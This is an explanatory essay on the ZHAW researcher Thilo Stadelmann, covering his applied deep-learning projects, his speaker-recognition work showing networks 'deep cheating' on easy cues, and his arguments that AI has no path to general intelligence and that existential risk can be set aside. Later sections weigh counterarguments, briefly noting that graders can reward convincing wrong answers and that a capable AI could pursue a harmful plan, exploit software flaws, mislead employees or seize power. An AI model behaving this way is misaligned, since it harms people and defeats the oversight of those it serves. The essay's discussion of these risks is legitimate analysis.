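# Thilo Stadelmann on what AI can do and how dangerous it is

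## Stadelmann's career and the lessons of applied deep learning

Thilo Stadelmann is professor of artificial intelligence and machine learning at ZHAW Zurich University of Applied Sciences, founding director of its Centre for Artificial Intelligence, and a frequent commentator on AI in German-speaking Switzerland. He describes AI as a useful tool in papers, talks and interviews, the best known of which date from 2023 to 2025. He sees no plausible scientific path from it to general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. He thinks the dangers worth acting on are human dependence on the technology and concentrated economic power, not human extinction.

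### Career and business interests

Stadelmann comes from Lemgo in north-western Germany. He studied computer science in Giessen and Marburg and took his doctorate at Marburg in 2010 with a thesis on voice recognition. According to ZHAW's page *Prof. Thilo Stadelmann, Dr. rer. nat*, he then spent two and a half years at the engineering firm TWT, first as a software architect and later running the IT department. On his academic website, he describes this period as work in the automotive industry and introduces himself as a follower of Jesus Christ. He joined ZHAW as a senior lecturer in February 2013, became a professor in 2018 and has directed the Centre for Artificial Intelligence since April 2021. The centre is due to become an institute in January 2027.

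He also has commercial interests in the field. He has been a founder and board member of AlpineAI, a Davos company that sells businesses a language-model product called SwissGPT, since July 2023, and has given paid keynote speeches through the Premium Speakers Agency since May 2023. A seller of AI tools benefits when customers believe that AI is useful and its risks are manageable, which is roughly what Stadelmann tells the public. One of his introductory guides recommends AlpineAI by name, though it discloses his affiliation on the first page. But his doubts about what neural networks learn predate the company and go back to research he was already presenting in 2021.

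### Machine learning, explained with cats and dogs

Machine learning means setting a program's behaviour by fitting its parameters to examples instead of writing rules by hand. In January 2025 Stadelmann explained the idea to general readers in *A guide to AI*, using photographs of cats and dogs. Any rule about fur or head shape will have exceptions, but it is easy to collect photographs and label them. The computer receives each photograph as an input, x, which is a list of numbers, one for each pixel. Each label, y, is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat.

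So that the procedure fits on a sheet of graph paper, Stadelmann shrinks every photograph to two pixels, x₁ and x₂. A photograph is then a single point. Dogs tend to lie near other dogs and cats near other cats, and a straight line can separate the two clusters:

θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ = 0

The three θ values are the parameters. For any photograph, the program calculates the left-hand side and answers "dog" if the result is zero or more and "cat" if it is negative. Suppose a dog sits at (2, 5) and a cat at (4, 1), and the program starts with θ₀ = −4, θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 1. The dog scores 3 and the cat scores 1, so the program calls both dogs and makes one error. Lowering θ₀ to −6 shifts the line so that the dog scores 1 and the cat scores −1, which removes the error. Training repeats such adjustments over the whole collection of photographs until the program can't reduce the error further. A new photograph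 at (3, 5) then scores 2, so the program calls it a dog.

A real photograph has far too many pixels for this, and the relation between pixels and species is too complicated for a straight line. Deep learning therefore replaces the line with a neural network of many layers, whose parameters can number in the billions and can give the boundary almost any shape. The principle of learning stays the same, and according to Stadelmann it also applies to large language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT. Their input is a stretch of text and the label is the next word, so the labels come from the text itself. The network assigns a probability to every word it might add, rather than choosing between two answers. It then adds one word and predicts again from the longer text.

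Stadelmann draws two consequences. First, such a model can be fluent but wrong, because training favours the plausible next word, which may not be true. Second, the model lacks whatever was missing from its data. This second point needs care even in the toy example, where the line classifies the photograph at (3, 5) although it was in nobody's collection. He accepts that models generalise in this way when the examples are numerous and representative, so the disagreement is about how far beyond its examples a model can generalise. His account also leaves out a later stage of training. After next-word prediction, developers now use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives a reward for the good ones.

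### Six projects outside the laboratory

Before language models dominated public discussion, Stadelmann's group spent years building smaller networks for companies. *Deep Learning in the Wild* (Stadelmann, Amirian and colleagues, July 2018) describes six of these projects and, unusually for the field, what went wrong in them.

The most instructive example is the inspection of balloon catheters, medical devices used inside the body. The network had to find scratches and bubbles on thin, transparent, reflecting plastic, which trained inspectors sometimes need a microscope to see. About half of the two-year project went into finding the right lighting and camera settings. The labels were also a problem. Inspectors naturally mark a scratch once and follow it by eye as the balloon turns, but the network processes each image separately, so the unmarked images trained it to classify scratched balloons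 as sound. Rotating training images by 90 degrees, a common way to get more data, would have done more harm because it turns a scratch along the balloon into one around it. Only lengthwise scratches are likely to tear the balloon and leave it in the patient, which can be fatal. The images alone don't show which scratches are dangerous, so the developers needed the manufacturer's experts to tell them.

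The sheet-music project aimed to turn scanned pages into a digital score. No suitable training data existed, so the researchers spent a year generating artificial pages. The black note head made up more than 55% of the symbols on them, while another symbol occurred only once. Standard object detectors, designed for photographs of a few large objects, did very poorly on pages with hundreds of tiny ones, so the team designed its own network, whose training was unstable at first. The artificial pages were clean, but the network also had to cope with torn and stained paper. To prepare it, the team printed several hundred sheets on different papers and photographed or scanned them.

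The face-matching product compared a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, and the hard part was detecting impostors who held up a picture of another person's face. The public test collections were too easy because their makers had used few cameras and few kinds of lighting. Stadelmann and his colleagues eventually combined three detectors and added models that checked the orientation and quality of the image. Another system, which divided newspaper pages into articles, performed poorly on pages that contain no articles, such as classified advertisements and television listings. It worked better with a separate model for each publisher.

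The last two projects involved less perception. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to play a business-simulation game scored so rarely at first that it had almost nothing to learn from. The programmers had to add intermediate rewards and fix some of its choices with handwritten rules. The sixth project compared two academic systems for choosing machine-learning methods automatically with a partner company's simpler tool, which searched at random. The company's tool came third, with an average test score of 0.70 against 0.75 and 0.77, but was still good enough for commercial work.

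In a talk the same month, *Machine Learning for Pattern Recognition @ ZHAW*, Stadelmann (2018) drew lessons from the experience about data, robustness and interpretability. Collecting data takes much longer than anyone plans. In *Lessons Learned Today for AI of Tomorrow*, Stadelmann (2021) called lopsided data, and data that change between training and use, "typical, not abnormal". Robustness, the ability to keep working when the data change, takes deliberate effort in training. Interpretability, the ability to see what a network bases its decision on, helps developers find faults and gives users a reason to trust the network. The evidence for the lesson about interpretability is the weakest of the three. The 2018 team showed that a network looking for abnormalities in X-rays concentrated on joints and visible defects, but the X-rays were a stand-in for the catheters, and the network had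 classified all the published examples correctly.

The music project showed that these difficulties could be reduced with more data and effort. By October 2021 Stadelmann could report that the system's average precision had risen from 16% on artificial pages to 73% on harder, real ones, after the team had added more examples of rare symbols, trained for longer and included scanned scores. In January 2025 he added that ChatGPT and similar tools had so far been unable to replace any of the industrial systems his centre had built, some of them in use since 2017. This is his judgement of his own work, without a published comparison, and it concerns the models of 2024.

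### Fifteen years of voices

Stadelmann's best evidence about what networks learn comes from his specialty, speaker clustering, and includes a correction of his own earlier result. The task is to sort recordings by voice without knowing how many people are speaking or who they are.

In *Unfolding Speaker Clustering Potential*, Stadelmann and Freisleben (2009) tested software for telling speakers apart on studio recordings of 630 people from TIMIT, a standard collection. Given the candidates in advance, the software identified every speaker correctly. Without that information, it misclassified 99.84% of the same recordings when sorting them by speaker. To find out what the software was missing, they turned its internal data back into sound and asked 20 people to do the sorting. With the original speech of seven speakers, the listeners grouped an average of 6.55 speakers correctly. With sound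 rebuilt from the software's voice models, which could be mistaken for boiling liquid, the average fell to 3.0.

The software cut speech into 20-millisecond frames and recorded which sounds occurred but not their order, so rhythm and melody were lost. A first program that took account of order cut the error for a subset of 40 speakers from 12.5% to 6.25%. In his doctoral thesis, *Voice Modeling Methods for Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2010), Stadelmann concluded that leaving out timing artificially limited accuracy. This work led to the prediction that good modelling of timing should cut errors by a factor of ten.

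Deep learning seemed to bring the expected improvement. In *Capturing Suprasegmental Features of a Voice with RNNs for Improved Speaker Clustering* (2018), Stadelmann, Glinski-Haefeli and colleagues trained a recurrent network, a type designed for sequences, and reduced the error for the 40 speakers to 2.19%. The network did best with stretches of speech about 400 milliseconds long, within the range that the 2009 work had suggested. They took this as a sign that it had learned rhythm and melody, although they noted that only listening tests could settle the matter. Stadelmann was less guarded in his July 2018 talk. He called the modelling of clean voices "largely solved" and described the improvement as an order of magnitude, "as predicted", although the published average had improved by a factor of nearly six.

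Both arguments for success were indirect. The network was capable of using timing, and its results were consistent with its doing so. Neururer, Dellwo and Stadelmann tested this directly in *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Speaker Recognition Do Not Learn Supra-Segmental Temporal Features* (2023), which a journal published in 2024. A network of this kind receives speech as a spectrogram, a picture in which each column shows the frequencies present at one moment. They shuffled the columns, which preserves every sound but destroys rhythm and melody, so a network that relies on them should get worse. They trained and tested four networks on intact speech, then trained and tested fresh copies on shuffled speech, and averaged five runs each time. The task here was verification, deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. The table gives the equal error rate, the error at the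 setting where false matches and false rejections are equally frequent.

| Network | Clean speech (TIMIT), intact | Clean speech, shuffled | Noisy speech (VoxCeleb), intact | Noisy speech, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 6.38% | 5.78% | 25.75% | 28.50% |
| Recurrent (2018 design) | 3.53% | 3.54% | 20.67% | 26.58% |
| ResNet | 4.96% | 5.80% | 12.49% | 20.36% |
| Fast ResNet | 12.20% | 8.95% | 2.39% | 6.60% |

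On clean speech, the recurrent network, which was credited in 2018 with capturing rhythm and melody, did exactly as well without them, and the convolutional network did slightly better. The researchers set aside the Fast ResNet's clean-speech results because it needs far more data than TIMIT offers. Even a crude model that stored only each speaker's average spectrum beat the convolutional network. Neururer and colleagues called the phenomenon "deep cheating". They conjecture that the sounds alone quickly bring the error down, and that training does not switch to timing because this would raise the error before it could fall further.

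The paper's title slightly overstates what the test shows. Shuffling shows that the networks could do without timing, but the researchers concede that a network might model it anyway. Two of the networks performed much worse when trained on intact speech and tested on shuffled speech, so they had learned something about order. The researchers attribute this drop to the mismatch between training and test.

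Stadelmann drew a general lesson from the episode. In *Deep-learning-based speaker recognition*, a Zurich lecture on early results of the test, Stadelmann (2021) called deep networks "lazy". In the 2025 guide, Stadelmann wrote that current learning algorithms take the path of least resistance instead of building understanding as a person would. The clean-speech results support the first part of this claim well. If a network can reach a low error with an easy cue, training does not push it to find a harder one, and nobody can tell from its score which cue it used.

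The guide leaves out the right-hand side of the table, which complicates the lesson. VoxCeleb consists of recordings made in ordinary surroundings, with background noise and other people talking. Every network did better there with intact speech, and shuffling nearly tripled the error of the best one. Timing may have mattered because the easy cue was no longer enough, but VoxCeleb is also vastly larger than TIMIT, with more than a million training recordings, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. When the researchers made TIMIT itself harder by electronically flattening the differences in timbre between speakers, the recurrent network gained only a little from intact timing (19.34% error against 21.04%), and the convolutional network still did better without it. This suggests that more data is part of the solution. Neururer and colleagues proposed that large-scale pre-training and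 the transformer design used in language models might help networks learn the timing information that these had missed.

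## Whether today's AI is on a path to general intelligence

The speaker-recognition networks had learned less than their scores suggested, and Stadelmann makes a similar point about AI as a whole. He thinks people are mistaken when they infer understanding from a fluent performance, and that the name "artificial intelligence" encourages the mistake.

### One name for two things

In his January 2025 guide, Stadelmann separates two uses of "AI" that he says share only their spelling. The first refers to a branch of computer science that mimics intelligent behaviour without copying biology and without a unified theory of intelligence. He calls it a toolbox with two compartments. One holds logic and search, which helped the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and now find routes in navigation systems. The other holds machine learning, which is behind the current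 boom. In the second use, "AI" is an empty phrase that people fill with science fiction, such as machines that improve themselves until nobody can control them. He says the field's founders chose the name in the 1950s to attract funding.

He traces the science-fiction meaning back to Laplace's demon, an imagined being that knows everything about the present and can therefore calculate the future. He says Laplace invented the demon to show that the idea was absurd, because data are never complete and models never perfect. This misreads Laplace, who thought the world was deterministic and used the demon to explain why people, who know far less, need probability. The argument also doesn't apply to general intelligence, because people manage with incomplete data and imperfect models, and a machine that matched them could do the same.

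The distinction is still useful against sales talk, but it can't show what the toolbox will eventually produce, because some companies are using its tools to try to build what the science fiction describes. In the handbook chapter *AI*, Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026) argue that definitions of AI differ more because of philosophical presuppositions than because of evidence. They propose a cautious definition of AI as the simulation of behaviour usually associated with human intelligence. That definition sets no upper limit on what AI could do. Although a simulated storm gets nobody wet, a simulated calculation gives a real answer, and much of what people want from intelligence is more like the calculation.

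### Plausible, not true

His technical argument starts from next-word prediction. Stadelmann, in *How not to fear AI*, a TEDx talk of April 2025, wrote it as the probability of a token (a word or part of one), given the tokens before it:

p(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₂, …)

Training adjusts the parameters to make the collected texts as probable as possible, which means maximising the sum of log p(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₂, …) over every token in the collection. Nothing in that sum refers to the world, so if a false sentence is common, the model scores better by assigning it a high probability. Stadelmann accepts that the resulting model is very useful on average and can even outperform people, but he says it has no concept of truth.

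Stadelmann's example is a riddle he gave to a leading "reasoning" model, one that works through intermediate steps before it answers. A surgeon, "who is the boy's father", says he can't operate on the boy because the boy is his son. Who is the surgeon to the boy? The model computed for ten seconds and answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. That is the correct answer to a similar riddle, common on the web, that tests whether readers assume surgeons are men. He concluded that such limitations would remain "with GPT 5, 6, 7".

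Two years earlier, in *Die Macht der künstlichen Intelligenz* ("The power of artificial intelligence"), Stadelmann (2023) had used a more personal example, showing an audience in Berlin a machine-written biography of himself. It named his employer and field correctly but placed his doctorate at Stuttgart instead of Marburg. The same slides list three basic limits of language models and explain each by how the models work. Models have no concept of facts because they interpolate between examples, and no circuits for correct logic because they answer immediately. It is hard to make them follow rules because they draw their words at random from a probability distribution.

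The explanation for the second limit was out of date by the time of the TEDx talk, since the model that failed the riddle did not answer immediately. The failure is real, but Stadelmann reports only one question to one unnamed model, and it proves less than he concludes. People also let a familiar pattern override the words in front of them. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although the ark was Noah's. Such an error shows that a system relies on familiar patterns, but people who make it can still reason.

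### The DJ and the musician

Stadelmann's best-known comparison is between AI and a DJ. A DJ can create some kinds of music very well, but only by remixing recordings, and some genres, techniques and settings are impossible with turntables. Stadelmann said AI similarly works by "cleverly interpolating between pre-recorded behaviour samples". It simulates selected aspects of human behaviour and differs from people in kind. Albisser, in *Warum man KI nicht fürchten muss* ("Why there is no need to fear AI"), a Swiss trade-press report on the talk, states the claim more strongly, saying that much of music-making is impossible for a DJ in principle.

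How far the comparison holds depends on the size of the samples. A DJ who can only play whole songs is very limited, but one who can cut recordings into single notes and put them in any order can produce any melody a pianist can. A language model works with pieces of words, so recombining old material doesn't limit what it can write. Its ability depends on whether it has learned good rules for combining the pieces, which has to be tested.

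The comparison also conflates having a mind with matching people's performance. In a 2023 interview quoted in *AI expert Prof. Dr. Thilo Stadelmann and the hype surrounding Artificial Intelligence* (Schlangenotto, 2023), an article for his speaker agency, he said that the question of consciousness did not arise for the time being for a supportive tool. That may be right, but most forecasters define general intelligence by what a system can do. The same article quotes him as saying that intelligence involves "much more than machines will ever be able to do" and that AI designed to serve people "can become arbitrarily intelligent". The two statements are consistent only if "intelligence" means something like a human mind in the first and problem-solving ability in the second. If so, he has not ruled out very much about how well AI could solve problems.

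Stadelmann opened his TEDx talk with Kasparov, who mistook a random move caused by a bug in Deep Blue for a sign of higher intelligence, lost his nerve and went on to lose the match. Stadelmann concludes that fear did more to beat Kasparov than the machine did. But within about ten years, even a calm champion couldn't keep up with the best chess programs. Those programs could only play chess, which supports his point that one superhuman ability doesn't make a general intelligence. Language models are harder to dismiss on this ground because one model can write software, translate a letter and solve mathematics problems.

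### What he said about ChatGPT, 2023 to 2025

Stadelmann was enthusiastic about ChatGPT from the start. In *ChatGPT etc*, a talk on 2 April 2023 with slides credited to his colleague Mark Cieliebak, Stadelmann (2023) said that generative AI had passed the "usefulness singularity", meaning that it had suddenly become useful for many everyday tasks. He said that when users could check the result, it worked well and made work about five times faster. He called it dangerous for laypeople because it invents things. A conversation on the slides shows why checking matters. ChatGPT correctly named Neil Armstrong as the commander of Apollo 11, but a few answers later it named Michael Collins instead.

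The same year he wrote an article for the newspaper *Finanzen und Wirtschaft* with Pascal Kaufmann and Benjamin Grewe, with a headline about ChatGPT starting a tech revolution. In the 2025 guide, Stadelmann cites the article for the narrower claim that the revolution was in usefulness, since the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, dated from 2017. Anyone could now see the benefit after trying ChatGPT for five minutes. ZHAW's *Prof. Dr. Thilo Stadelmann* also lists a piece in *NZZ am Sonntag* with a headline about a coming "kambrische Explosion" (Cambrian explosion), a reference to the burst of new animal forms some 540 million years ago. Newspapers usually write their own headlines, so this is weak evidence of what he thought.

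He was more cautious in an interview with the financial adviser Swiss Life Select, which Schlangenotto quoted in July 2023. He called ChatGPT "a kind of sparring partner" that needs a knowledgeable user. He said current technology would never remove all the errors, because the chatbot can't distinguish what it has made up from what exists. He said in Premium Speakers' *Thilo Stadelmann*, a June 2023 question-and-answer page, that an incredible amount happens in the field in half a year.

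In the April 2023 talk, Stadelmann predicted that the technology would be greatly refined over the next two years without changing fundamentally. He repeated the forecast for another two years in *Artificial intelligence*, an October 2024 lecture. He predicted that scaling (training larger models on more data) would lead to AI agents, systems that use software tools to take many steps towards a goal by themselves. It would not lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field.

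Both two-year periods are now over, and the forecast was fairly accurate about methods. Developers still train large neural networks on text, and the main addition, reinforcement learning, is an old technique. But if he meant that stable methods would keep AI's abilities modest, he was wrong, because refining those methods was enough to take AI much further.

### The alternative he works on

Stadelmann does not think machine learning has reached its final form. In the guide, he wrote that insights from neuroscience might cut the data and electricity AI needs by orders of magnitude. They might also produce better "world models", internal representations of how things behave that rely more on cause and effect and less on statistics. The result would be "a kind of 'machine common sense'", but not general intelligence. Three months later, he stated that no principles other than machine learning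 at scale were on the horizon of research. That is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in the guide, since he was working on other principles himself.

The theoretical basis is *A Theory of Natural Intelligence*, which Stadelmann published with Christoph von der Malsburg and Benjamin Grewe in April 2022. It is about how animals and people learn so much from so few examples. The three researchers argue that both the natural world and the brain are highly structured. A genome is far too small to list all the brain's connections, so a few rules of growth must generate them. In their theory, these rules produce "net fragments", small groups of neurons whose connections support one another. The fragments match regularities in the world, so the brain starts with useful expectations and needs few examples to learn something new.

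*The Cooperative Network Architecture*, in the March 2026 issue of *Neural Computation*, turns the idea into a working model of vision. An ordinary image network passes signals through its layers in one direction. In this model, neurons that respond to neighbouring parts of a picture also excite one another if they have often been active together. Neurons that fit the surrounding pattern therefore keep each other active, while those set off by stray noise become inactive because no others excite them. Overlapping fragments then join into a larger net that represents the whole shape. Pascal Sager, Stadelmann and their colleagues found that the model could learn fragments without labels, recombine them to represent unfamiliar patterns, complete figures with missing parts and withstand noise.

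This addresses a weakness Stadelmann knows well from industrial work, where networks fail when images differ from the training data. But the result is early, and the researchers present it as a foundation for object recognition. They didn't test causal reasoning or language. The result also weakens the DJ comparison, because here his own group counts building new patterns from stored fragments as a strength.

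### Training on right answers

The main technical reply to "plausible, not true" is reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, in which a grader scores the model's answers. Suppose 95 of 100 versions of the surgeon riddle on the web have the answer "mother". A model that only imitates them will give "mother" a probability of about 0.95, even when the question is changed so that the surgeon is the father. Now suppose a grader gives 1 point for "father" and 0 for "mother" on the altered question. The model's expected score is its probability of answering "father", which starts at about 0.05, so training can raise the score only by raising that probability. Training then favors the correct answer even if another answer is more common on the web.

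This works only as well as the grader. A grader that can't tell correct answers from convincing ones will reward convincing answers even when they are wrong, which is Stadelmann's problem again. Training on graded questions also may not carry over to other questions, as the reasoning model's failure on his riddle suggests.

Formal proofs in mathematics face an unusually strict check, in which a small program tests every step against the rules of logic and rejects any that is merely plausible. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The system proved that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium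 Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

AlphaProof's language model had to find steps that were good as well as plausible, because the checker could only reject bad steps and guessing would practically never produce a long proof. The model could not simply copy published solutions, since the Olympiad sets new problems every year. This weakens a possible defence of Stadelmann, that the checker ensured the proofs were correct and the language model only made suggestions. In support of that defence, he had already noted in 2023 that developers address the limits of models from outside, by adding tools.

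His objection therefore holds for a model trained only to imitate text, but it does not establish a general limit on machine learning. It remains partly valid where answers can't be reliably checked, which includes most questions of history, law, business strategy and personal advice.

### The forecast of capable assistants

In January 2025 Stadelmann made his most specific forecast, that AI systems could be as useful as capable personal assistants within five years. He called this a plausible extrapolation from language models that prompt themselves for a while before returning a result, and said it did not require general intelligence. He thought nobody could reasonably predict AI's development more than five years ahead.

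In March 2026 Stadelmann and colleagues published *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, about systems that operate a computer or phone through clicks, typing and other actions. They judged that the agents were not yet mature enough for everyday use, citing gaps that included poor generalisation to unfamiliar software, inefficient learning and limited planning. They also criticised the field's tests as too simple and too far from real working conditions. The systems in a survey are already some months old when it appears, so these findings fit the agents of 2025 better than those of late 2026.

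His forecast runs until January 2030, so the survey's conclusion doesn't count against it. Capable assistants would not show that AI is close to general intelligence, since he expected them to arrive without it. The gaps the survey lists matter more for that question. An agent has to do more than repeat recorded behaviour to cope with unfamiliar software and plan a long task, so progress there would count against the DJ comparison.

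### Tasks and jobs

Stadelmann's view of employment rests on the same idea of AI as a tool. He wrote in the guide that AI automates individual tasks, not whole jobs. His example is radiology, which some people expected to decline once computers could read X-rays well. Some places now have a shortage of radiologists, because reading images is only part of the job.

This argument is strong while AI handles a few separate tasks, but it weakens as agents take over the work between them, such as deciding what to do next and noticing that an earlier step went wrong. If AI can take over a share p of working time and does that part five times faster, the figure from his April 2023 talk, the work takes (1 − p) + p/5 of its original time. With p at 20%, that is 84%, and even an infinitely fast machine could not bring it below 80%. With p at 90%, it is 28%.

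American figures so far show no sudden replacement of workers. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 16% of employees use AI at work daily. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. If AI were already doing whole jobs on a large scale, productivity would probably be growing faster.

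These figures fit Stadelmann's view but can't confirm it. So few people use AI every day that the figures may only show that companies adopt technology slowly. Workers' share of income fits his view less well. Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929 (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, December 2026). But AI may not be the cause, and workers' share of income can fall without mass unemployment.

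### How long it might take

Forecasters who follow this evidence closely still disagree by a decade or more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in large part because of the progress in mathematics.

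The researcher Ege Erdil is slower to change his views. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own improvement, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation is 2040.

Erdil's forecast allows for many of the obstacles Stadelmann points to, including slow adoption and work that is hard to specify, but only as reasons for delay. Stadelmann claims there is no plausible scientific path to general intelligence, which would require an obstacle that more training, better graders and new designs can't remove. His main candidate, the lack of a concept of truth, did not stop AlphaProof from finding correct proofs.

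## How seriously to take an AI catastrophe

Stadelmann's view of human extinction follows from his doubts about general intelligence. He argues that if nobody can build a machine that outthinks people, there is no need to fear losing control of one. *Evidence-based AI risk assessment for public policy* presents this argument to the officials who regulate, fund and buy AI. The three-page debate article went online in 2025 and appeared in the January 2026 issue of *Public Money & Management*.

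### Ten risks, one of them set aside

Stadelmann takes a list of ten risks from a 2024 magazine article, which he says he chose only because it is typical. He briefly assesses each risk and usually says what governments should do. The list includes dependence on AI, monopoly, misinformation, job losses and bias, but it begins with existential risk, which is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future.

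Stadelmann devotes three sentences to existential risk. He argues that the alleged threats depend entirely on the assumption that general intelligence or superintelligence is imminent, and that no plausible scientific path leads to either. He thinks the predictions attract attention because the people who make them are visible and economically powerful. He therefore calls the risks "purely hypothetical" and says they "must not drive current policy".

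Two more premises come from the rest of the article. One is the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a normal technology, which will spread and be governed like earlier general-purpose technologies. The other is that, for long-term risks, it is enough to monitor the evidence. As long as these risks look hypothetical, Stadelmann wants policymakers, organisations and participants in public debate to ignore them in practice.

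Going through a list makes him address every item, which is an advantage. But he doesn't estimate how likely each risk is or how much harm it would do, and without both estimates nobody can tell whether an unlikely disaster matters more than a common nuisance. He also takes his decisive judgement as a premise. He treats AI as normal "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary" and supports this with two 2025 papers on neural networks. One objects to describing a model's intermediate text as thinking, and the other questions optimism about how networks represent what they learn.

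Like his own work on voices, these papers give reasons to doubt what present networks have learned, but they don't show what later systems will be unable to do. One can evidently have these doubts and still worry about losing control of AI, since Jeff Clune co-wrote both the second paper and *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which warns of that danger.

### Where the alarm comes from

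Stadelmann attributes the alarm about AI to the worldview of those who raise it. He relies on TESCREAL, a critical label that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave to a group of futurist philosophies. They include transhumanism, the wish to enhance people with technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. In his April 2025 TEDx talk, Stadelmann reconstructed the believers' reasoning that humans are only information processors on perishable hardware, so machines can soon become as intelligent as they are. On this view, the machines' intelligence then keeps growing, and people must upgrade themselves to keep up. In the January 2025 guide, he wrote that believers fear AI could ruin a glorious human future in space and therefore want drastic measures now.

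He had said much the same to a Christian audience in an interview reported in Livenet's *Künstliche Intelligenz* on 3 December 2023. He dismissed the idea that AI might one day become conscious and exterminate humanity as science fiction and "lächerlich" (ridiculous). He said he heard no technical or scientific arguments from the pessimists, only ones based on worldview. The mass-market newspaper *20 Minuten* also ran a fact-check of three AI horror scenarios, which ZHAW lists among his media appearances.

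Other scholars support part of this explanation. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes the field's bold predictions to vague theory, the worldviews of interested parties and opportunism. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers to identify the unstated assumptions behind the idea of AI existential risk. They write that whether AI could escape human control is "highly contested". That dispute is a good reason for uncertainty, but it is not enough to support Stadelmann's verdict.

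The origin of a belief can't show that it is false, though it does affect how much someone's word is worth. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of danger after a warning = odds before × P(warning if dangerous) / P(warning if safe)

Suppose a committed futurist would issue a warning with probability 0.9 whether or not AI was dangerous. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the warning is not evidence either way, and Stadelmann is right to that extent. But this leaves the odds that AI is dangerous unchanged, and only an argument about AI itself could lower them.

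Officials who follow Stadelmann's 2025 advice and set worldviews aside must discount his own hope about AI along with other people's fear of it. In the Livenet interview, he said that the matter was one of worldview, not science, and that believers in a loving God had the same scientific right to spread hope. He is admirably open about this, and in his October 2024 lecture he advised listeners to be outspoken about their worldview. He could reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict a technology, which is reasonable when the restrictions are costly.

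TESCREAL is also a poor explanation for the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. People can object to the death of everyone now alive without being longtermists. The danger depends on what AI can do, so it doesn't require the view that people are machines. And many of the futurists under the label expect AI to bring paradise and want it sooner, so their shared philosophy can't be the whole cause of the alarm.

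His claim that the alarm contains no technical arguments goes too far. The guide says this of an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, much of which extrapolates trends in computing power and algorithms. The extrapolation may be wrong, but it is a technical argument. A 2023 open letter asked for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, and the guide cites researchers who called the risks in the letter "hypothetical" and "imaginary". Gebru was one of them, so the rebuttal and the TESCREAL diagnosis come partly from the same person.

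### What happened to Kasparov

In his TEDx talk, Stadelmann uses Kasparov's fright at a move caused by a bug in Deep Blue to warn about fear itself. ZHAW repeated the story in its report on the talk.

The bug was real. Nate Silver reported in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), from an interview with Deep Blue's co-designer Murray Campbell, that the program had failed to choose a move late in the first game and had played a random one instead. Silver also thinks the move unsettled Kasparov. But the talk leaves out that Kasparov won that game. He lost the second after the computer played unexpectedly well, resigning in a position that analysts soon found he could have drawn. He then drew three games and quickly lost the sixth, losing the match 3½ to 2½.

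Kasparov therefore probably lost at least half a point to nerves, as Stadelmann's account would suggest. But nerves could decide the match only because the machine was already about as strong as the world champion. The story shows the harm that overestimating a machine can do, but it doesn't address what happens when people underestimate one.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic researchers, compares Deep Blue with AlphaGo to warn against the second mistake. In acTVism's *Forscher warnt: „Übermenschliche KI würde uns alle töten“* (2025) ("Researcher warns: 'Superhuman AI would kill us all'"), he points out that Deep Blue could play only chess, while the design of AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion in 2016, could also master chess and other board games. People could have said then that AlphaGo was more general than its predecessors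 but that a Go program threatened nobody. Soares calls this a fallacy, because the danger comes from later systems. However, one could say the same of any improving technology, so his argument needs a reason to expect that more capable AI would be harmful.

### Superhuman without being all-knowing

The impossibility of Laplace's demon doesn't rule out superintelligence either, because a machine would only have to do better than people. No computer can examine every possible chess game, yet ordinary programs now beat every human player.

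A better version of his argument would begin with chaos. In some systems, such as the weather, small errors in measurement grow rapidly. If an error starts at size ε, doubles every day and ruins the forecast when it reaches size D, the forecast is useful for

T = log₂(D/ε) days

If errors double every day, making the measurements a thousand times more accurate extends a forecast by only about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. If wars and markets behave like this, even a vast increase in intelligence would improve foresight only a little, and a machine's long-range plan to seize power would probably fail.

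This limits some of the more extravagant scenarios. But people face the same limit, so a machine could still gain an advantage by predicting slightly further ahead or reacting faster. Finding a flaw in software or misleading an employee requires hardly any long-range forecasting.

### Danger without consciousness

In the Livenet interview, Stadelmann ridiculed the idea of a machine that becomes conscious and then turns on humanity. The main argument that AI is dangerous does not depend on machines becoming conscious. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the AI textbook that Stadelmann's guide calls definitive, has long made this argument.

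Russell worries about systems that pursue a fixed objective. Suppose a system scores plans by profit. Plan A earns 10 and harms nobody, while plan B earns 11 but does damage worth 100 that the score leaves out. The system chooses B without malice, and a more capable system would find more plans like B.

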